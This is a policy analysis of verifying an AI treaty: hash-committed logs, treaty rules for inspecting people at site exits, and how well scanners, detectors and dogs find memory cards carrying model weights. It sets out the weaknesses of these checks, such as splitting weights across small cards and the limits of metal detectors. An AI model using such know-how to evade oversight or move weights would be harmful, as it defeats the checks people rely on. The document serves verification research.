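Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported on February 14 in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) that nothing in the papers changed the agency's conclusions about the extent of Iraq's laser enrichment program. The documents were real and were outside the official archives, but they revealed no new program. An AI engineer with old training logs on a laptop at home could look just as suspicious, whether or not the host had told her to keep them there.

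### Knowing which files are missing

The inspectors in Iraq never had a reliable list of the records that should have existed, and this hurt both sides. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991. In a letter that Butler quotes, it later told the Security Council that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded", so UNSCOM had to work from the debris. At one site, UNSCOM could account for only 12 of an estimated 100 tonnes of missile components.

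In March 2003, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* still described the lack of documents as an obstacle. Iraq said it had destroyed most of them. After the invasion that month, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old chemical munitions. Iraq had apparently got rid of both its weapons and much of the evidence that could have proved it had done so.

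Hash commitments could give AI inspectors such a list. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system built around them. It would work as follows:

1. Devices attached to the data center's network capture evidence of what the servers are doing and compute fingerprints of it.
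2. The inspecting side receives only the signed fingerprints. The host stores the records themselves for as long as the agreement requires.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the fingerprints at random. The host has to enter the matching records into an isolated computing system inside the facility.
4. That system checks the records and releases an answer in a format that both sides have agreed on in advance.

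The devices make the fingerprints automatically, so the system does not rely on a developer to register its own prohibited model. But it does rely on the inspectors knowing about the data center and on physical security there, including monitoring of who enters and leaves. Like any hash commitment, it cannot show whether a courier has carried out a copy of the weights.

The fingerprints are much more useful against a host that hides or destroys its records, because the gap shows even if the content is lost. The inspectors don't need to check everything to find it. If the host has removed a fraction *f* of its records and the inspectors ask for *n* of them at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing record is:

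*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

To have a 95% chance of finding a gap, the inspectors need about 300 requests if 1% of the records are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are missing. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even 3,000 would be a small sample.

Whether this deters the host also depends on what happens after the inspectors find a gap. Cankaya borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied opponents that cheat only if they can avoid detection. Cheating does not pay for them if:

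*chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain*

A treaty could easily set the penalty for missing logs too low. Suppose a host's logs prove it broke the cap on computing. If missing logs bring only a reprimand and breaking the cap brings a severe penalty, the host is better off losing the logs. Whether it gives them to a courier or erases them makes little difference here, because the inspectors see the same gap either way. To remove the incentive, the treaty would have to treat an unexplained gap about as seriously as the violation the logs could have shown.

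Treating every fault as a violation would be harsh on honest hosts, because drives in large data centers fail all the time, and the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya points out that a fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating, a cosmic ray that changed a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. The paper therefore recommends that the two sides test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, with the host disclosing more at each step until the cause is clear.

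A treaty could also require the host to keep several copies of each record on separate drives at the site. If each drive has a 2% chance of failing in a given year and failures are independent, the chance that three drives all fail in that year is 1 in 125,000, even if nobody replaces the first one that breaks. Fires and software faults can destroy several copies at once, so the real risk would be higher, but those events leave evidence that inspectors could check. A host that blamed ordinary drive failures for the loss of all three copies would be hard to believe.

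## What do existing treaties let inspectors do to people leaving a site?

Registered digital fingerprints can show that a log is missing, but not that someone is carrying a copy of the weights out in a jacket. Finding that copy would require searching people as they leave. None of the main arms-control treaties gives foreign inspectors a right to do this, and the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly exempts people from inspection at the exits.

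### The exit rules for chemical sites

The exit rules are in Part X of the convention's verification annex, titled *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Once inspectors have reached the perimeter, paragraphs 26 to 31 work as follows:

- **Paragraph 26:** Inspectors identify the vehicle exits, keep traffic logs, and photograph and film the exits and the traffic. They may also go, under escort, to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there.
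- **Paragraph 27:** Inspectors and host may agree on extra procedures, such as sensors, random selective access and sample analysis.
- **Paragraph 28:** All of this takes place in a band outside the perimeter, at most 50 metres wide.
- **Paragraph 29:** Inspectors may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. If the host withholds full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected violation.
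- **Paragraph 30:** People and vehicles going in, and people and "personal passenger vehicles" coming out, are not subject to inspection.
- **Paragraph 31:** Exit monitoring may continue for the whole inspection but may not unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal work.

The inspection itself can last 84 hours from the time the team gets inside, or longer if the host agrees. On the slowest timetable, inspectors could watch the exits for six and a half days. If 100 people left at the end of each 12-hour shift, the inspectors would see about 1,300 departures but have no right to open anyone's rucksack.

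The US government has published its reading of each paragraph in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. It takes personal passenger vehicles to include cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles that individuals own, but no government, military or commercial vehicles. At a data center, the rules would work out roughly like this:

| Leaving the site | May inspectors record it? | May they inspect it? |
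|---|---|---|
| Supplier's lorry or contractor's van | Yes | Yes, under managed access |
| Driver of the van | Yes, as part of the traffic | No |
| Technician's own car or pick-up | Yes | No |
| Technician on foot with a rucksack | Probably | No |

The "probably" in the last row is an inference from the wording. Paragraph 26 first mentions "vehicular exits" but then refers to "exits and exit traffic", and paragraph 30 rules out inspecting people without mentioning cameras. Inspectors could therefore probably film who left on foot, when, and with how much luggage. This would give them names to ask about later, but the cameras would not detect a memory card in a pocket.

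Bags are another unclear case because paragraphs 29 and 30 do not mention them. A rucksack presumably counts as part of the person wearing it, but it might count as part of the vehicle if it is on the seat of a van. A courier could avoid this ambiguity by carrying the card in his pocket.

Even the right to inspect vehicles is limited. According to the American analysis, US negotiators insisted on the words "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to inspect every vehicle. The 50-metre band also limits inspectors. The perimeter that the accusing state requests must run at least ten metres outside any building, so inspectors at the exits couldn't stand in the lobby, where a bag check would be easiest.

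Exempting people from inspection as they leave a site does little to weaken checks for chemical weapons. The convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility leaves out plants that can make less than a tonne a year. If a worker could carry 10 kilograms past the gate unnoticed, moving a tonne would take 100 trips, and the reactors and residues would still be at the site.

The exemption left a gap for paper, since a chemist could walk out with a production record in his pocket. The managed-access rules also let the host remove sensitive papers from offices if they are unrelated to chemical weapons. The negotiators could accept this because paper was only one of several kinds of evidence. At an AI site, files are most of the evidence, and one of them is the prohibited model itself.

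### Could the host agree to a search?

Paragraph 27 might offer a way around the exemption, since it allows extra procedures by agreement. The wording partly supports this, because the list of procedures is open ("inter alia"). Sensors, random selective access and sample analysis are only examples, and the two sides could add a bag check. Elsewhere in Part X, random selective access means that inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings to look into, and they could choose every tenth departing employee in the same way. On this reading, paragraph 30 only limits what inspectors can demand, and a host that wants to clear its name can waive that protection.

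An inspector could also invoke paragraph 49, which obliges the host to make every reasonable effort to show that any "object, building, structure, container or vehicle" that inspectors cannot fully access is unrelated to the suspected violation. A suitcase is arguably both an object and a container. But paragraph 49 is one of the rules on managed access, and it would be odd if it allowed an inspection that the exit rules had ruled out.

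The main argument against using paragraph 27 is that paragraph 30 has no exception for agreement, although the drafters included such exceptions elsewhere. Inspectors may enter buildings within the 50-metre band "if the inspected State Party agrees", and the 84-hour limit applies "unless extended by agreement". Lawyers also generally hold that a specific rule, here the one about people, prevails over a general one about extra procedures. The technician's consent may also be needed, because a government can't always consent to a search of her pockets on her behalf.

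The American reading doesn't quite settle the question. According to the analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors may carry out the extra procedures in paragraph 27 with the host's permission. The analysis doesn't exclude people from these procedures, but on paragraph 30 it uses the word "prohibiting", which is stronger than saying that inspectors lack a right. It links the prohibition to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

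Inspectors can therefore probably ask for a search but not insist on one. If the host and the technician both agree that she will open her bag, probably no one would object. The host's own guards could probably also search staff under domestic law while inspectors watched, because paragraph 30 covers inspections under the treaty, not an employer's rules for its workers.

Paragraph 27 depends on agreement, so a host can refuse without violating the treaty. If an AI treaty copied these paragraphs, hosts with nothing to hide would allow bag checks, but a host using someone to carry out storage media would probably refuse them.

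### Why the drafters left people out

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, completed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The drafting papers show who wanted tough challenge inspections, but they contain much less about the rules for site exits.

The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia submitted a joint text on challenge inspections on July 15, 1991, according to the *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991). Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the text set out US proposals that the other three countries had co-sponsored (Hansard, 1991).

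The final round was quick. The next year's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) allows a fairly exact timeline:

- **June 4, 1992:** Twelve states, among them China, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted a paper of their own on the article that covers challenge inspections.
- **June 9:** The committee put Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, in charge of negotiating the article, with the ambassadors of Pakistan and France as its "main advocates".
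- **June 22:** The committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, presented a new draft of the whole convention.
- **August 10:** He presented the revised draft that the committee then sent on.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already had the final treaty's exit rules in its June 22 version. The wording of paragraphs 26 to 31 is the same in both, including the exemption for people.

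Four days later, von Wagner described the main disputes in his *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Some delegations would give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare for access. Others would accept 72 hours, a third group wanted 144, and someone had suggested six months. Some wanted nearly unrestricted access to the site, while others wanted to let the host, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over it. His account of these disputes doesn't mention exits or searches of staff.

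The Chinese and US closing statements in August don't fill the gap, because neither mentions the exits. China complained that the draft placed "undue emphasis" on extremely intrusive, short-notice challenge inspections. The United States said the text lacked some challenge inspection provisions it would have preferred, but did not name them.

The United States wrote the 1991 proposals, but according to the American analysis, its own negotiators narrowed the final wording of the rule on vehicles. The analysis gives both the Fourth Amendment and national security as reasons. While pushing for short-notice inspections abroad, the United States also sought to limit what inspectors could do to Americans at home. The analysis also notes that the host's duty to monitor vehicles before the inspectors arrive is compatible with the Fourth Amendment, because the host only has to watch the traffic, not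 stop or search it.

This explains the American position, but other governments may have had different reasons. Some may not have wanted foreigners to search their citizens, and others may have seen no need for searches because a person can't carry out a tonne of nerve agent.

The June draft does give inspectors investigating an alleged chemical attack the right to interview and examine people who may have been affected. They may also collect samples such as blood and urine and see medical histories. But these people are possible victims and usually have good reason to cooperate, while a worker leaving a suspected site may be part of the violation.

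Nobody knows how the exit rules would work in a real dispute. According to an undated leaflet from BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that hosts chemical inspectors at American companies, no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere when it was written. Governments did hold trial inspections, and the 1991 committee report lists about a dozen papers on them, including joint ones by Canada and the Netherlands and by Poland and the Soviet Union. But the participants in a trial are all on the same side, so nobody has a reason to smuggle anything out.

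### The size rule at missile factories

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors spent years watching factory gates in each other's countries. The treaty banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, which came from a plant in Votkinsk. The plant went on making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a first stage that looked like the SS-20's. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and monitor its exits around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

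What they could inspect depended on size. Under the INF Treaty's inspection protocol, any vehicle that could contain an intermediate-range missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave through a single monitored portal with no more than one road and one railway line. The site could have at most two other exits, which the inspecting side could equip with sensors. The START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, applied the same principle to mobile intercontinental missiles and their first stages. In general form, the rule is:

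*a vehicle or container is open to inspection only if it is large enough to hold the missile or the specified stage*

American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk from 1988 until 2009, first under the INF Treaty and then under START, but they had no right to search people walking out of the site. The first stage of an SS-20 was more than eight metres long, so workers' bags and cars were far below the minimum size for inspection.

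The rule suited both sides. Inspectors could be confident that anything too small to inspect under the rule was also too small to hold a missile. The host could protect its other secrets by keeping them in small containers, which it knew in advance the inspectors would never open.

A size limit would not work for data storage media as it does for missiles. A microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, and the first stage of an SS-20 missile had more than 100 million times its volume. A limit low enough to include the card would also include keys and coins, so it would exempt almost nothing that people carry.

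A limit on storage capacity would fail for a different reason, which is that a file can be split across several cards and rejoined without loss. Suppose a treaty exempted any card of up to 128 gigabytes because no frontier model fits on one. A courier could carry the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3's weights on 13 such cards, or 13 employees could take one each. A missile stage cut into 13 pieces, by contrast, would be useless. An inspector also can't tell a card's capacity by looking at it, because the label may be false.

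The size rule could still be useful for AI hardware. A server with eight AI chips is far too big for a pocket, so an AI treaty could let inspectors search only vehicles and crates large enough to hold one. This would help stop a host from moving its computing equipment out before inspectors can count it, but it would not stop people from carrying out the files.

### Nuclear material and nuclear tests

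Nuclear inspectors face a problem much more like that of the memory card, because a dangerous amount of plutonium is also small. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount a state could make a bomb from. As solid metal, this takes up about 0.4 litres, and a thief could carry it out in smaller portions.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements give its inspectors no right to search workers. Inspectors examine records, measure nuclear material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. They may not direct the facility's staff to carry out any operation. The Additional Protocol, which many states have accepted since 1997, gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, but it doesn't let them search people either. If a nuclear plant searches its workers at the exit, it does so under the state's own security rules.

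The IAEA can manage without such searches largely because it keeps accounts of the material:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The same plutonium can't be in two places, so if a worker takes some home, the closing stock falls and the difference shows up in the accounts. Measurement errors make that difference harder to detect at plants that handle large amounts, which is one reason the agency also uses cameras and seals.

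If a technician copies model weights to a memory card, the original files stay in place and nothing is missing from the inventory. An AI inspectorate therefore couldn't rely on material accounting, the method that lets nuclear inspectors avoid searching workers as they leave.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, has no provision for searching people. Its on-site inspections would look for traces of a nuclear explosion across an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The permitted techniques include flights over the area, photography, radiation measurements, seismic monitoring and drilling. The evidence would be underground, so people leaving the area could not carry it away.

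The nearest thing to a search of staff happened in Iraq, when Diane Seaman chased two men through a laboratory and took their briefcases. She was working under resolutions that the UN Security Council had imposed after a war, and the men had aroused suspicion by running. Neither would normally be true of technicians going home after a shift in a country that had joined an AI treaty voluntarily. Governments that wanted a right to search them would have to draft it without any earlier treaty text to copy.

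## Can an exit search find something as small as a memory card?

National law offers a model for searching staff, which arms control does not. In the United States, everyone who leaves an area where a plant handles weapons-usable uranium or plutonium must pass at least two searches. This is probably the strictest routine exit search in civil industry. It can detect half a gram of plutonium, but it works by detecting radiation and fairly large pieces of metal, and a memory card emits no radiation and contains no piece of metal that large.

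### Two searches on the way out

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses civil nuclear sites, applies its strictest rules to operators with more than a certain amount of material. It calculates the amount in grams, with extra weight for plutonium and the rarer uranium-233:

*amount = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)*

A site reaches the threshold if it has 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium. The uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Few sites reach the threshold. The main ones are two plants in Virginia and Tennessee that supply fuel for the US Navy's reactors.

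Three sections of federal regulations deal with the exits. The first two are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, and the third is in its *Additional requirements for physical protection at non-power reactors*. As of July 2026, they required the following:

- Section 73.45(e) sets the goal. Only authorised material may leave, in confirmed amounts, and barriers must channel everyone to exit control points where the operator can detect theft.
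- Section 73.46(d)(9) sets the method. Each person who leaves undergoes at least two separate searches for concealed material. If the area holds only alloyed or encapsulated material, the second search may be random.
- Section 73.60(b) covers research reactors and other reactors that don't generate power. It requires one search of each person, package and vehicle, by hand or with equipment.

Section 73.46 also requires at least two armed guards at each control point while it is in use. A team of at least two people, none of whom may have access to the area, must search everything else that leaves, including rubbish and tools. The operator may not tell its staff that an NRC inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the host always has advance notice.

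In June 2026 the NRC proposed to relax many of its security rules. The explanation of the changes to section 73.46 in NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) covers drills, exercises and guards' fitness tests but doesn't mention exit searches.

### How good the nuclear detectors have to be

These sections don't specify how sensitive the equipment must be. The NRC recommends figures in two guides, and operators may use other methods if they can show that those work.

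| Equipment | Test object | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detector | 100 grams of nonferrous metal, anywhere on a person | At least 90% | At most 1% |
| Radiation detector | 0.5 grams of plutonium in at least 3 mm of brass | 50%, with 95% confidence | Under 0.1% |

The first row comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.7, *Entry/Exit Control for Protected Areas, Vital Areas, and Material Access Areas* (1980), and the second from its Regulatory Guide 5.27, *Special Nuclear Material Doorway Monitors* (2015).

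The 1980 version of Guide 5.7 is still current, but NRC's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, marks it for revision. According to NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* from May 2025, staff plan to publish a draft by the second quarter of fiscal year 2027 (January to March 2027). The review warns that without Guide 5.7 there would be no official guidance on meeting sections 73.45 and 73.46.

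Guide 5.7 recommends sending people through two separate sets of equipment, each with a metal detector and a radiation detector, and each watched by a different guard. Someone who triggers an alarm empties their pockets and walks through again. If the alarm sounds a second time, guards search the person by hand or ask them to undress in private. If the guards find an object they can't identify, they keep it and hold the person until they know it isn't nuclear material.

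An exit search with a 50% detection rate would very likely catch a thief who took plutonium half a gram at a time. Collecting 2 kilograms would take 4,000 trips, and if each trip had an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of completing even ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The plant's accounts would also show a growing loss. Someone carrying out a copy of model weights needs only one trip and leaves no such loss. An exit search for data would therefore need a much higher detection rate to provide similar protection.

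### Why nuclear plants pair two kinds of detector

Radiation detectors count the gamma rays and neutrons that reach them. Some of these come from natural sources, so the detector keeps a running average of the background and sounds an alarm when:

*G > B + n√B*

Here *B* is the average background count, *G* is the count while a person stands in the doorway, and *n* is a number the operator sets, usually between 4 and 10. The square root of *B* is the normal random variation in the background count. If the background is 400 counts, the variation is 20, so with *n* at 4 the alarm sounds above 480 counts. Random variation alone would trigger it in about 1 in 30,000 checks.

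Dense metal absorbs radiation, so a thief could try to use it as shielding to bring *G* below the alarm level. The metal detector is there to find that shielding. The test object in Guide 5.7 is nonferrous because some of the best shielding metals, such as lead, contain no iron. Unshielded material sets off the radiation detector, and enough metal to shield it sets off the metal detector.

Neither the radiation detector nor the metal detector works for data. A memory card emits no radiation, so *G* stays at the background level however sensitive the detector is, and the courier needs no shielding. The metal detector therefore has to find the card itself. A microSD card weighs about a quarter of a gram, most of it plastic and silicon, while the nuclear test object weighs about 400 times as much.

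Guards at a nuclear plant can check a suspicious lump of metal with a hand-held radiation detector and know within minutes whether it is dangerous. A guard who finds a memory card on someone leaving an AI facility still doesn't know whether it holds anything sensitive.

### What metal detectors respond to

A walk-through metal detector generates a changing magnetic field in its doorway. The field makes electric currents flow in any metal that passes through, and those currents create a weak second field, which the detector measures. Larger pieces of metal and better conductors produce stronger signals.

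Distance matters even more. The detector's field weakens on its way to the object, and the object's response weakens on its way back. For a small coil and a small object, the signal falls with roughly the sixth power of the distance, so halving the distance makes the signal about 64 times as strong. This is why a hand-held detector a few centimetres from someone's clothing can pick up much smaller objects than a walk-through detector can.

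#### The smallest test objects

Public standards show what buyers normally expect of metal detectors. The US Justice Department's standard for walk-through models, *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003), has three object size classes. The large class covers handguns, and the medium class covers knives. The small class covers small weapons and items someone could use to injure a person or defeat a security device, such as a handcuff key.

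To pass the test for these objects, the machine must detect the hardest test object to detect, in its least favourable position, in 50 out of 50 passes at walking speed. It must also work at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. For the two larger classes, harmless items may set off the machine in no more than 5 out of 25 passes. This limit allows a far higher false alarm rate than the NRC recommends.

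Newer standards go somewhat smaller. GlobalSpec's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) lists a current standard for doorway detectors. The standards body ASTM has another for hand-held detectors, with a "very small" class below the small one. A GlobalSpec article on research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives razor blades and keys as examples of very small objects. A double-edged razor blade weighs only a little over half a gram, but it is all steel, so a machine that detects one could still miss a memory card.

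Some makers claim that their walk-through metal detectors can find small items. According to Security Magazine's *Walk-Through Metal Detector Detects Small Items* (2011), one Rapiscan model, sold for prisons, mints and electronics factories, detects "microprocessor and memory chips". On its product page, CEIA describes the *SMD 601 PLUS* as the most sensitive walk-through detector and lists razor blades and bullets among the objects it can find. Both are sales claims, but Rapiscan's suggests that electronics makers already screen staff for stolen chips this way.

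#### The price of more sensitivity

A detector sensitive enough for a card would respond to much of what people normally wear. Paulter's standard requires measurements to be made with a "clean tester", someone with no significant metal on them. The tester must leave behind items such as belt buckles, metal buttons, coins, glasses with metal frames, hearing aids, jewellery, keys, zips and shoes with metal arches. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, tells passengers that the detectors also respond to metal inside the body, such as artificial joints and pacemakers.

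A metal detector may detect a memory card under test conditions and still be nearly useless at a shift change, because almost everyone sets it off. Work clothes without metal would help, and a site with a permanent search could issue them, but inspectors who arrived at short notice would have to screen people in the clothes they had worn to work.

Some newer metal detectors are designed to pick out larger weapons and ignore everyday items. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has a public test for them, the *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method*. These detectors suit stadiums, where crowds need to keep moving, but the everyday items they ignore are closer in size to a memory card than the weapons are.

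Buyers can't rely on official settings for hand-held detectors either. Britain's Department for Transport (DfT) requires them to detect both ferrous and nonferrous metal, but it doesn't certify them or set a required sensitivity.

Larger media are much easier to find. A portable SSD often has an aluminium case and weighs more than a hundred times as much as a microSD card. A host facing an ordinary metal detector might switch from portable SSDs to cards, which usually take much longer to fill. The delay would not matter to a host that had months to prepare, but it might matter to one that started copying after notice of an inspection.

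#### Ferromagnetic detectors

Airport metal detectors generate a magnetic field. Many people call them magnetometers, which NIST points out is wrong because a magnetometer only detects magnetic fields. Ferromagnetic detectors do use magnetometers, to measure the small disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field when someone walks past with a magnet or a piece of iron or steel. Hospitals use these detectors to keep steel objects away from MRI scanners, and prisons use them to find mobile phones.

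The method works well for phones, whose loudspeakers contain magnets, and for hard drives, which contain stronger ones. Copper, aluminium and gold don't set off the detector, so coins and jewellery cause fewer false alarms than they do with an ordinary metal detector. But a memory card stores data as electric charge and has no magnet or motor, so this type of detector has very little to measure. At a data center, the prison equipment would probably catch forgotten phones but miss memory cards.

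### Scanners that image the body

#### Millimetre waves

Most airport body scanners use millimetre waves, which are radio waves with wavelengths of a few millimetres to about a centimetre. These waves pass through clothing and bounce off skin. The scanner measures the reflections, and software marks places where they differ from those of a bare body. The scanner can therefore detect plastic and ceramics as well as metal, which helps in a search for a memory card because the card is mostly plastic.

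The difficulty is size. An imaging system cannot easily distinguish details much smaller than half the wavelength it uses:

*wavelength = speed of light ÷ frequency*

One common type of scanner works at 24 to 30 gigahertz, which gives wavelengths of 10 to 12.5 millimetres. A microSD card is hardly larger than one wavelength, so it would cover only a few distinguishable points in the image. Newer scanners work at 70 to 80 gigahertz, with wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, and should produce a more detailed image. The software might still not mark the card, because makers designed it to find weapons and explosives. If it marked every object as small as a card, it would also mark buttons and folds.

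False alarms have been a problem even at normal settings. Germany tested scanners on passengers at Hamburg airport in 2010 and 2011, and the interior minister then postponed introducing them because too many people carrying nothing had set them off. The technology has improved since then, but governments keep the detection requirements for airport scanners secret, so there is no public equivalent of Paulter's size classes to compare with a card.

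Airports don't treat the scanner as a complete replacement for metal detectors. In its *Smart Security Guidance Document for Passenger Screening* (2019), the airports' trade association, ACI, expects walk-through detectors to remain a key part of screening at many airports, and describes setups with and without them.

#### X-rays at diamond mines

Diamond mines and data centers have a similar problem. A worker can carry out something small and valuable that contains no metal and gives off no radiation. Some mines in southern Africa X-ray workers on their way out. The machine sends a narrow beam through the person and builds a picture from what reaches the other side, as a hospital X-ray does. De Beers developed one such machine, and engineers later adapted it for emergency medicine, where doctors use it to image a patient's whole body in seconds.

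X-ray scanning is probably the most promising imaging method for finding memory cards. X-rays have far shorter wavelengths than millimetre waves, so the card's size is much less of a limit. The copper and gold in a card also absorb X-rays more strongly than soft tissue does. Diamond mines need to find stones of around half a carat, which are about 5 millimetres across. But cards are flat, unlike diamonds, so success with diamonds doesn't establish a detection rate for cards.

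The obvious drawback is the radiation. The American standard for X-ray scanners of this kind, ANSI/HPS N43.17, limits the dose to 0.25 microsieverts per scan for machines in general use and 10 microsieverts for those in limited use. It also limits the total dose from one facility's scans to 250 microsieverts per person per year. For comparison, people receive about 2,400 microsieverts a year from natural sources on average. The limits allow for:

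- 1,000 scans a year at 0.25 microsieverts each;
- 25 scans a year at 10 microsieverts each.

Someone who works 12-hour shifts leaves the site about 180 times a year. At the higher dose, the annual limit would allow the site to scan that worker on only about one in seven exits, which is a reason to pick people at random. A challenge inspection is short enough to scan every exit. If it lasted six and a half days and the worker left seven times, the seven scans would give a total dose of at most 70 microsieverts, well within the limit.

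The legal objection is harder to answer than the medical one. Under the IAEA's 2014 basic safety standards, X-ray imaging of people to detect theft is unjustified whatever the dose, and imaging to detect smuggling is normally unjustified, though exceptions are possible. A treaty could try to claim such an exception, but its inspectors would then be asking states to depart from the usual advice of another international inspectorate.

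### Methods that look for electronics

The methods described so far detect metal, shape or density. Two others target storage devices more directly, but neither reliably distinguishes a memory card from other electronics people carry.

#### Semiconductor junctions

Every memory chip contains junctions between differently treated layers of silicon. A junction conducts electricity better in one direction than in the other, so it distorts a radio signal that reaches it. If the incoming signal is a wave at frequency *f*, part of the distorted signal comes back at multiples of that frequency:

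*signal sent at f → response at 2f and 3f*

A non-linear junction detector transmits a radio signal and listens for multiples of its frequency, which a chip produces by distorting the signal. A detector that transmits at 2.4 gigahertz, for example, can listen at 4.8 and 7.2 gigahertz, where it would otherwise receive very little. The chip doesn't have to be switched on, which is why security teams have used these detectors since the 1970s to search rooms for hidden microphones. Corroded joints between metals also distort signals, but they tend to respond more strongly at three times the transmitted frequency than at twice, so the operator can often tell them apart from electronics.

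In principle this method suits memory cards very well, because it responds to the chip rather than to the small amount of metal around it. Makers advertise some models for finding SIM cards, which are about the same size as a microSD card, but those claims are about searching rooms and don't give a detection rate for memory cards on a person. The operator also has to hold the antenna close to the person and move it slowly, and the strength of the response depends on the circuit.

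The detector would also respond to a phone, a smartwatch, an electronic car key, a hearing aid and probably the worker's badge. Everyone would have to put these aside first, and some people with medical devices can't. This would be easier at a site that already keeps phones out. *Data hall risks for owners* (2023), from the British authority NPSA, suggests that data center operators consider having people hand in their phones before they enter sensitive areas, and that they keep a register of authorised devices.

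#### Dogs

Police forces already use dogs to find hidden storage media. Connecticut State Police developed the training and had their first dog ready in 2012, according to Nextgov's *These Police Dogs Sniff Out Electronic Devices* (2018). The dogs learn to recognise triphenylphosphine oxide, a chemical that the police say is in the coating of every device with memory. An officer told Nextgov that "these devices can't be made without it".

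The dogs have since spread well beyond Connecticut. In *Dogs Are Sniffing Out Electronics*, Thompson puts the number in the United States at about 130 and reports that handlers say the dogs can locate microSD cards. He says a single business in Indianapolis trained them all. That can no longer be true of every such dog, because the U.S. Secret Service now has its own training program, described in its *Electronic Detection Dogs Equip Agencies with High-Tech Tracking Partners* (2025).

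A Seattle detective told Thompson that about 30% of the time, her dog finds devices that investigators had missed. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from real searches of homes and other premises, where a dog can take its time and nobody knows how many devices it missed.

The dogs may be responding to something other than triphenylphosphine oxide, the compound named in the police account, because it is a solid that hardly evaporates at room temperature. DeGreeff, Cerreta and Rispoli (2017), in *Feasibility of Canine Detection of Mass Storage Devices*, analysed the vapours that storage devices give off to judge whether dogs could detect the devices. The study was independent and used actual storage media, but it did not test searches of people. By 2020, forensic chemists still hadn't established which compounds the dogs respond to, and trainers disagreed about whether to train them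 on whole devices or on single components. The smell may also differ between makes and models.

A data center would be an unusually hard place for a dog trained to smell storage devices, because the building contains thousands of drives and technicians handle them all day. Even if the dog correctly recognises the smell on someone's sleeve, that person may just have replaced a drive an hour earlier. Screeners should not treat an alert as proof until they have measured how often dogs react to technicians who are carrying nothing.

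Handlers can also influence the result without meaning to. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, had 18 teams of dogs and handlers search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers had told the handlers that the target scent might be there, and in most searches the handler reported at least one alert. At an inspected site, a handler from either side would have reason to hope for a particular result.

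Suitable dogs are also scarce. A Connecticut instructor said that only about one dog in 50 passes the tests for this work, according to Inverse. For weapons and explosives searches at the entrance, the NRC recommends in Guide 5.7 testing each dog individually, having a substitute ready and using dogs only as a secondary aid, because they may not stay effective for long.

### Time, radiation and privacy

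The methods differ greatly in the burden they place on the people screened. The times in the table are rough estimates for screening one person who does not set off an alarm. The five-second estimate for walk-through detectors matches the longest gap Paulter's standard allows between repeated test passes.

| Method | Time per person | Ionising radiation | Main cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
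| Walk-through metal detector | 5 seconds | None | Alarms can reveal implants |
| Ferromagnetic detector | 5 seconds | None | Little |
| Millimetre-wave scanner | 10–15 seconds | None | A machine examines the body's outline |
| Transmission X-ray | 15–20 seconds | Up to 10 microsieverts | An image of the inside of the body |
| Hand-held metal detector | 30–60 seconds | None | A guard works very close to the body |
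| Semiconductor-junction detector | 1–2 minutes | None | The same, and all electronics set aside |
| Dog | 5–10 seconds, with breaks | None | Fear, allergies or religious objections |

A shift of 100 people would need about eight minutes to pass through one walk-through metal detector. If they were screened with one semiconductor-junction detector at two minutes per person, the last person would wait more than three hours. A host could fairly call that an unreasonable delay under exit rules like those for chemical sites.

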